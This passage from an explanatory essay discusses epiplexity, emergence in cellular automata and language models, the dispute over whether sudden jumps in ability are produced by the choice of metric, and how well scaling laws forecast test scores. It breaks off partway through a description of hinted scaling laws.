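Here $Z_i$ is a piece of training data and $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that piece. If four pieces took 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode when they arrived, and the finished network would have needed 2 bits for each, the estimate is $3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4$ bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss keeps falling substantially over a long period.

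The computing budget covers training and use. A network with $N$ parameters takes about $6ND$ operations to train on $D$ tokens and $2N\mathcal{D}$ to predict a test set of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens. Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and, for each budget, select the network with the shortest two-part description.

They admit that the area is only a rough estimate, because the subtraction does not strictly give an upper limit on the length of the network's description or guarantee that one can decode it in time. Their more rigorous method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions at each step. This takes two to ten times as long. The rough estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute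 numbers.

In a comparison of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

### Three short programs

Finzi and colleagues got some of their cleanest results from cellular automata simpler than the Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. They trained language models to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

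| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour, but takes the opposite state if it or its right neighbour is alive | Makes no progress | Maximal | Low |
| 54 | Switches state if at least one neighbour is alive | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

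Rule 15 moves the pattern one cell at each step and swaps living and dead cells, so after 48 steps the swaps cancel and the pattern has only moved 48 cells. Rule 30 produces rows that the networks could not predict at all. Rule 54 produces a mixture of disorder and moving patterns like gliders, and the networks kept learning about them as their budgets grew.

Given the starting row, the final row has zero Shannon entropy under all three rules. The programs are almost the same length and take the same number of steps. Someone who compared their code would have little reason to expect such different results.

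### Learning what the program did not contain

To predict data, a network sometimes has to learn a method that the program that generated the data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then added the clues.

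They built a small version of this with rule 30. A network saw a row of 32 cells with up to five of them hidden, and had to predict the whole row four steps later. Its loss eventually fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible value. To reach it, the network had to use the early part of the answer to infer the hidden cells and then apply the rule to predict the rest. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it was in effect testing every possibility. Its epiplexity also rose as they hid more cells, although the program that generated the data only ran forwards.

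The order of the data can have a similar effect. The researchers trained some models on chess games with the moves written before the final position, and others on the same games with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position requires a sort of reconstruction. At larger budgets, the position-first games had more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity. After further training, the position-first model solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first model and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

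These results suggest one way a network could acquire abilities that nobody programmed. Predicting the data with limited computation may require methods that the source of the data did not need. But epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not what that structure is. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee that a model will be good at any particular task.

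### Emergence for two observers

Their definition of emergence compares two observers, one of whom has far more computing time. Let $\Phi$ be the rule for one step, $X$ the starting state, and $k$ the number of steps. Both observers know $X$, its size $n$ and the number of steps. The system shows emergence if, as $n$ grows,

$$S_{\text{weak}}(\Phi(X) \mid X) - S_{\text{strong}}(\Phi(X) \mid X) = \Theta(1)$$

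$$S_{\text{weak}}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) - S_{\text{strong}}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) = \omega(1)$$

The symbol $\Theta(1)$ means that the gap stays within fixed limits, and $\omega(1)$ means that it grows without limit. So the two observers find about the same amount of structure in one step, but over many steps the weaker observer finds more, and the gap widens as the system gets larger.

The Game of Life illustrates how a weaker observer could find more structure than a stronger one. Both can predict one step by applying the rule. To predict a thousand steps, the stronger observer can use the same short program and apply the rule a thousand times. The weaker one lacks the computing power to do this, and does better with a much longer program containing a catalogue of blocks, gliders and other patterns, with their speeds and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues expect the useful catalogue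 to keep growing with the size of the board. They have not proved that Life meets their definition, and think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy its patterns.

They tested the idea on rule 54, with 64 steps between the first row and the last. One kind of network predicted the last row directly. Another, which they call looped, predicted every fourth row, 16 rows in all, so each prediction covered four steps. Predicting intermediate rows required extra computation and extra description, and networks that predicted only two, four or eight rows had no advantage.

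At small budgets the direct network gave the shorter description. As its budget grew, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, the looped network became the better choice, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues argue that the direct networks had been learning more and more about gliders and collisions, while the looped network now had a large enough budget to apply the rule itself. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because it comes from description lengths and not from looking inside the networks for anything that represents a glider.

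The rule is only eight bits long. Giving it to the weaker observer can shorten the observer's total description by only about eight bits, plus a small constant, because any program could have included the rule itself. So a weak observer can know the complete rule and the complete starting row and still have nearly all the structure left to learn. Similarly, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation, given enough time, but AlphaZero needs its tens of millions of parameters because it does not have that time.

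This notion of emergence is close to weak emergence in the unexpectedness sense, but it is more precise because it compares two computing budgets instead of asking who expected what. It does not match weak emergence in the simulation sense. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out which cells will be alive under rule 30 is to simulate it. But an observer with less computing power finds more noise and no extra structure, so rule 30 would not count as emergent for Finzi and colleagues.

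They also expect the drop in epiplexity to be unusual. For text and other natural data, the equivalent of applying the rule might be simulating the physics of the world that produced the data, which would take more computation than any realistic budget allows. Within realistic budgets, more computation should then reveal more structure.

### When people are the observers

In these experiments the bounded observer is a neural network observing data, but when a network surprises its developers, they are the bounded observers and the network is what they observe. Turing described the second case when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

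The definitions carry over easily to a person, because they do not require the observer to be a network. Let $X$ be a set of prompts, $Y$ the replies, and $w$ the model's program, weights and settings, including the seed. Then $S_T(Y \mid X, w)$ is what a person with budget $T$ still has to learn, and $H_T(Y \mid X, w)$ is what stays unpredictable to them.

If the budget is large enough to run the model on every prompt in the set, both quantities are close to zero, since "run $w$ on $X$" is a very short program. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, makes the similar point that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the code. A developer who has the weights and a computer therefore has no lasting reason to be surprised by the reply to one prompt or the score on one benchmark.

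Surprise can last only where running the model would take more computation than the investigator has. One example is finding the replies to every possible prompt of 1,000 tokens. Another is finding the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet. In that case $w$ contains only the code, the data and the starting weights, so getting an answer by brute force requires the whole training run. In these cases, a person who knows the whole program is in the position of the weaker observer of rule 54.

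A long calculation can have a result that is easy to foresee, as with the cellular automaton rule 15, or one that seems hopeless to predict, as with rule 30, or one that becomes more predictable with study. A neural network's behaviour might be any of these, and knowing that it takes a lot of computation is not enough to determine which. One could investigate by training a small network to predict a large one's answers and examining its loss curve. The result would apply to small networks with that amount of training, and extending it to people would require a further argument.

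People also differ from the observers in the definition. Epiplexity depends on the best program that runs within the time limit, however hard that program would be to find. A team of engineers with the same time limit might never think of it, and $H_T$ would then understate their surprise. Nobody knows how to count the operations in an engineer's reasoning. The definition of emergence also concerns systems that grow without limit, whereas GPT-6 Astra is a single network of a fixed size. Applying the definition to language models would require specifying an endless series of ever larger models and showing that the gap between the two observers keeps growing.

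An observer who cannot predict the details may still be able to predict the overall pattern. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three simple equations with chaotic solutions, and had it predict states so far ahead that knowing the starting point made almost no difference to its loss. The model could not predict where a trajectory would be, but it learned the butterfly-shaped region where trajectories spend their time and roughly how often they visit each part. Similarly, a developer who cannot predict which of the 810,000 three-digit sums a future model will get right might still predict what share it will get right.

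## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by measurement?

Some reported jumps came from the way researchers measured ability, but others still appear under better measurement. If accuracy on three-digit sums stays near zero for several model sizes and then leaps to 80%, the smaller models' results are little help in predicting a future model's accuracy.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted published scores for five families of language models against training compute. On their graphs, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

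| Test | Models near chance | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 below $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | GPT-3 at $2 \times 10^{22}$, LaMDA at $10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla at about $10^{22}$ or less | The same families at 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context, on whether a word means the same in two sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, even at their largest (up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$) | PaLM at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

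GPT-3's score on the Word in Context benchmark had already misled people. The model did no better than guessing, so its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a model that uses the text on both sides of a word. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

Some of the suddenness comes from gaps in scale between the models tested. On MMLU, the Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters is near chance and the one with 70 billion is far above it. The larger model used about 66 times as much compute, and the family has no model in between, so the graph would look the same whether performance jumped or climbed steadily over that range.

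Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Two team members did the sorting by hand and admitted that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. Their lists contain 67 tasks with a jump and 58 with smooth improvement. On the rest, either no model beat chance or the results fitted neither pattern. A fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks showed jumps, although these subjects had supplied some of the earliest examples.

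"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considered whether the jumps appeared because the scoring gave no partial credit. On six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved steadily even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But on three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the jump remained even with scores that give partial credit. The paper concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

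### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave scoring a much larger role in explaining sudden jumps. Suppose a ten-token answer earns one mark if every token is right and zero otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

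| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token, $-\ln p$ | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss falls by a factor of three or four from each row to the next, the kind of steady decline that scaling laws describe. Someone who looked only at the last column would see a model that can't do the task, then one that occasionally can, then one that usually can.

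In general, let the loss per token fall with the number of parameters $N$ as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. For an answer of $k$ tokens,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)^k \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx k\left(1 - \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

Accuracy turns up more sharply as $k$ grows, while the number of wrong tokens just scales with $k$.

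The same reasoning makes the jump look much less sudden in the standard example, three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters score 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer consists of three digits that are right or wrong independently, the cube roots of those scores give per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and by 64 points between the last two. For per-digit accuracy, the rates are 64 and 44 points, so progress was already fast between the two smaller models and then slowed.

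The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge. A model that handles carrying badly will tend to get several digits of the same sum wrong. Their argument relies on the rough shape of the curve, not on exact values.

Multiple-choice scoring distorts progress in a different way. A model gets the mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.40 to 0.49 earns nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the full mark. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole exam, because an exam score is an average. The average rises gradually if questions pass the halfway point at different model sizes, and jumps only if many pass it at about the same size.

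Small tests can hide real progress. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten, because $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. With 10,000 questions, it would almost certainly get some right. Raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.4 to 0.5 makes a correct ten-token answer about nine times as likely, but that probability only rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, so the model will probably score zero on 100 questions both before and after the improvement.

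### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens you must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

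"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looked for sudden jumps on BIG-Bench using an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance across a family of models by the size of a typical step (the square root of the median squared step). A steady rise through 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 gives $80/20 = 4$, while a sudden jump at the end of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 gives $80/1 = 80$. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list of examples that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% came from two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives all-or-nothing marks for multiple-choice questions.

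The 92% is less decisive than it looks. If testers use those two metrics for most tasks anyway, they will turn up in most examples of emergence whatever the cause. It would help to know what share of the smooth tasks use them too. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will seem to jump by chance. (They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.)

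The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another set classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but it seemed to leap when a network had to get several in a row right to score at all. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump. The rescored arithmetic is better evidence on whether metrics produced any particular jump in a language model.

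The paper is more cautious than some of the publicity about it. It says that language models may have emergent abilities, and concludes only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer, however, told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Smooth curves can mislead too

A continuous metric can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is given a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:". Before training, it assigns the right letter a probability of about 0.00002. Once it has learned that one of four letters comes next, it may assign each of them 0.25. The loss on the right letter is then much lower, but the model still does no better than guessing.

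Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own data on three multiple-choice tasks. The loss fell for both the right and wrong options, and the two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) focused on this problem in their reply to Schaeffer, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and 28 smaller models on less data. All the models used the same architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared scores on twelve tests with pretraining loss instead of model size.

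Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which is equivalent to guessing evenly among nine tokens. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, the metric with which Schaeffer had removed LaMDA's jumps, did improve earlier. For a question with $C$ options it is

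$$\sum_{j=1}^{C} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Now compare two models that ignore the question completely. One always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The other gives every option 0.25 and always scores 0.75. The second model has half the Brier score and knows no more history or law than the first. On four-option exams, Du and colleagues therefore count only improvement beyond 0.75 as a sign of the ability. They suspect that Schaeffer's Brier scores were divided by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in question.

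This is a good answer for MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, so a small sample can't explain the flat stretch. It is weaker for the word problems, where Du and colleagues report only exact-match accuracy, the metric Schaeffer had criticized. They also found a bend in the curve more than a jump, with scores climbing gradually once the loss was below 2.2.

The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens. The broader pattern has some support from very different models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that small networks of several sizes, except for one "tiny" network, acquired the ability to recall earlier sequences at nearly the same pretraining loss.

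### Two hundred seeds

Nearly all the curves in this dispute come from one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

In one experiment, small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained networks from 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. The proportion that succeeded increased fairly gradually with network size.

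Chance differences between training runs can produce an apparent jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size might get 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another laboratory using different random seeds could find it at the second. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed gave a sharp jump as the network grew and another gave a nearly straight line.

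The runs still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. Harsh scoring therefore did not produce the groups, and Schaeffer's explanation does not cover this case. The idea that each ability appears at a particular size does not cover it either. In one series of networks, addition had a real minimum of three layers, below which no run succeeded. Above it, some runs succeeded at sizes much smaller than those at which most did, and a single run could easily give a misleading picture of where the minimum was.

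For larger models, the researchers used a method that needed less compute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or higher. The loss on the answers also showed a clear split at 10%, and the probability that a distribution with a single peak would look so divided was below one in a thousand.

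It is easy to read too much into these results. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model produced a valid answer at all. Randomising two parts of a trained model also differs from retraining it from scratch.

Grammar gave a clearer example of two different outcomes. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main auxiliary verb". The rules give different questions for a new sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer networks got essentially every such sentence right, and some got every one wrong. The three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they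 followed neither rule consistently.

Zhao's findings partly conflict with Du's. The pretraining losses of the 80 Qwen runs were spread smoothly around a single peak, but their MMLU results split into separate groups, so models with nearly equal loss had different abilities. Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not retrain each model with many random seeds. They may also have used sizes at which nearly every run succeeds. The rule that models with the same loss have the same ability can still be about right for averages or for large models.

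Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked such differences through training. They used Pythia, a public set of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, and studied five sizes with ten seeds each. In one task the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Most of the copies come from the later part of training, where they are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, though it tended to come earlier in larger models. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

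Probability is a continuous measure, so the sharpness here doesn't come from marking answers simply right or wrong. It may depend on using a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues focused on single prompts because the probability jumps at slightly different times for different prompts, and averaging over many would make the curve less steep.

By late 2026, specialists considered the mirage explanation partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how AI systems work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues write in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that carefully chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

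### Sharp, foreseeable and new

People in this debate tend to conflate whether a change is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the ability is new. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A sharp change in ability can be predictable. One threshold unit cannot compute XOR but three can, and algebra shows this before any training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a larger example, a retrieval task that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the mirage hypothesis. It is a good argument against the view that every jump comes from the metric, but when the minimum is known, the jump is predictable. Jumps that do come from the metric can also be predicted. If an investigator has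 worked out that the next model will get each token right 95% of the time, they can calculate that it will get about 60% of ten-token answers right, even if every model so far has scored close to zero.

Smooth changes can surprise people who were not looking for them. Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know all the tasks language models can perform from a few examples. If an ability improves by two points with every new model and nobody tests it until it reaches 70%, it will seem to have appeared suddenly. The steady fall of pretraining loss gives little warning because it averages over many kinds of text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the loss into parts for groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the smooth overall curve had hidden.

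Trends can also reverse. In Zhao's counting experiments, average accuracy first fell as the networks became wider, then rose. A researcher who had tested only the narrower networks would have predicted that wider ones would do worse.

The steepness of a curve is weak evidence about whether an ability is new. A model that gets 95% of tokens right may be doing the same thing as one that gets 50% right, only more reliably. An apparently new skill may also be a combination of old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that some supposedly emergent abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language, and working out the task from examples in the prompt. It proposes a stricter test, in which the large model must use a different kind of mechanism from the small one, and researchers should support this claim by altering the network and observing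 what changes.

Baherwani and colleagues did something close to this, though they compared earlier and later copies of a model instead of small and large ones. Inside a transformer, attention heads determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. Before the jump in the number task, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. That is fairly good evidence that the model had acquired a new way of doing the task. The Qwen experiment is a more modest case, since most of the successful models had mainly learned to answer with one of the available letters.

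None of this is evidence for or against strong emergence. The unbounded reasoner could list the successful addition networks before anyone trained them and work out the loss at which a model would first beat chance on MMLU. Evidence that every ability improves smoothly would be equally irrelevant, because a score can rise gradually whether or not the facts about the ability are deducible.

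## How well can abilities be forecast before a model is trained?

Researchers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss from much smaller models if they tune the small ones well. By late 2026 they could also forecast some test scores, in a few cases from models that scored almost nothing on the test. Nobody has a method for listing the abilities a new model will have.

### The law for loss

The most widely used scaling law gives the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

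$$L = \varepsilon + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers train a set of small models, measure their losses, and choose the five constants that fit best. Each term has its own meaning:

- $\varepsilon$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Several words could reasonably follow "My favourite colour is", and no network can know which one a stranger wrote.
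- $a/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- $b/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of training text.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1.7, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, and that the parameter and data terms are each 0.6 for some small model, so its loss is 2.9. Because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2, ten times as many parameters would halve the parameter term and reduce the loss to 2.6. Training on ten times as much text as well would reduce it to 2.3. Adding parameters alone could never reduce it to 2.3, because the data term would stay at 0.6.

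Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$. If a developer always divides the compute between parameters and text in the best way, the law simplifies to

$$L - \varepsilon \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

In the example the exponent is −0.15, so a hundred times as much compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and forecasting means extending the line.

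Forecasting from small models has been harder than it sounds. As Lourie and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the two most influential studies of scaling contradicted each other. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers gave early language models too little text. In 2022 another team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters, which matter most for small models. Laws fitted to models with under 100 million parameters gained a reputation for unreliability.

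Lourie and colleagues think the main problem was poor tuning. Before training a network, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the weights. The team fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but gave poor predictions for larger models. They got an accurate law only with 256 combinations.

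Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a combination at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A researcher who makes only a few tries may find good settings at one size and miss them at the next, and will then see no smooth curve. Fortunately, a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics chip.

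Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent sets of 128 runs, the laws agreed near the trained sizes but diverged further out, mostly because the estimates of $\varepsilon$ varied widely. In the example above, a law with $\varepsilon = 1.7$ gives losses of 2.9 and, with a hundred times the compute, 2.3. A law with $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and a slightly different exponent can match both values exactly. But at a hundred million times the starting compute, the first law gives about 1.78 and the second about 1.65.

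This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. One design was better at every size the team tested. The other appeared to overtake it at much larger sizes if each design had its own $\varepsilon$, but not if they shared one. The small runs could not show which assumption was right.

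### From loss to accuracy

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the developer needing a second formula to convert loss into test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined a common choice,

$$y = p\,e^{cx} + q$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the loss on text kept out of training, and $p$, $c$ and $q$ are constants fitted for each task. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend at all.

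The loss averages over many kinds of text, so it can hide progress on a single skill. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfect loss forecast by giving a standard formula the true future losses of their models. Its predictions of accuracy were still wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average over 66 tasks. A neural network given the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens and the accuracies from the first fifth of the training run was wrong by only 1.99 points, without using the future losses. A version given only averaged probabilities did worse, which shows that the average hides useful information. However, the method needs data from the first fifth of the run, so it cannot produce a forecast before training starts.

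The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on the test at a given loss. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at a given loss.

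Small changes to a test can have similar effects. On a test of common sense, one research group's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while another's followed a clean curve. The two groups offered different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show.

The 39% figure describes one study's models and tasks, and that last case is a reason not to read it as the share of abilities that are predictable. Some of the irregular curves might have become smooth with a wider range of models, more lenient scoring or more random seeds. But the tasks were well known, and the models came from ordinary research. A developer who sees a smooth curve in one set-up cannot assume it will hold in another.

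A group at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for one test. Suppose ten times as much compute raises accuracy from 20% to 40%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Another tenfold increase should bring it down to 0.52, which is an accuracy of about 59%. (For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.)

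Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to training runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K word problems. They argue that predicting the loss first and then converting it to a benchmark score is less accurate because the errors from the two steps add up.

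Their conditions were also easier than those Lourie and colleagues examined. All the models in this forecast had about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the team ignored runs less than five points above chance because those scores were too erratic. So the law works once small models can already do part of the test, but it does not help predict when models that score nothing will begin to succeed.

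### Giving small models a hint

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) at Stanford found a way to get information out of models that almost always fail. They used Delphi, a public series of language models built for studying scale, with training budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Every Delphi model trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. These scores are at the noise floor, where the differences between models are too small and accidental to form a trend.

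Many curves fit a series of scores near zero, including some that stay flat indefinitely and some that rise sharply at the next model size, so extrapolating from such scores is risky. In one of the team's comparisons, on AIME competition mathematics problems, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would answer nearly every problem correctly, but it answered only 12% correctly.

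The Stanford team made each test easier by a controlled amount. They gave models a hint of strength $H$, with $H = 0$ meaning the original test, and measured accuracy at many strengths. Take the problem "A baker fills 12 boxes with 6 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" A worked solution that does not reveal the answer might read: "Twelve boxes of six make 72 rolls. After selling 50, subtract 50 from 72." There were three kinds of hint:

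- Truncation puts the beginning of the solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.5$, the model sees the first of the two sentences.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random selection of words. At $H = 0.5$, it hides half of them.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token of the answer.

Logits are the raw scores that a network produces for all possible tokens before turning them into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit for token $j$, the mixed score is

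$$s_j = z_j^{\text{model}} + H\,z_j^{\text{teacher}}$$

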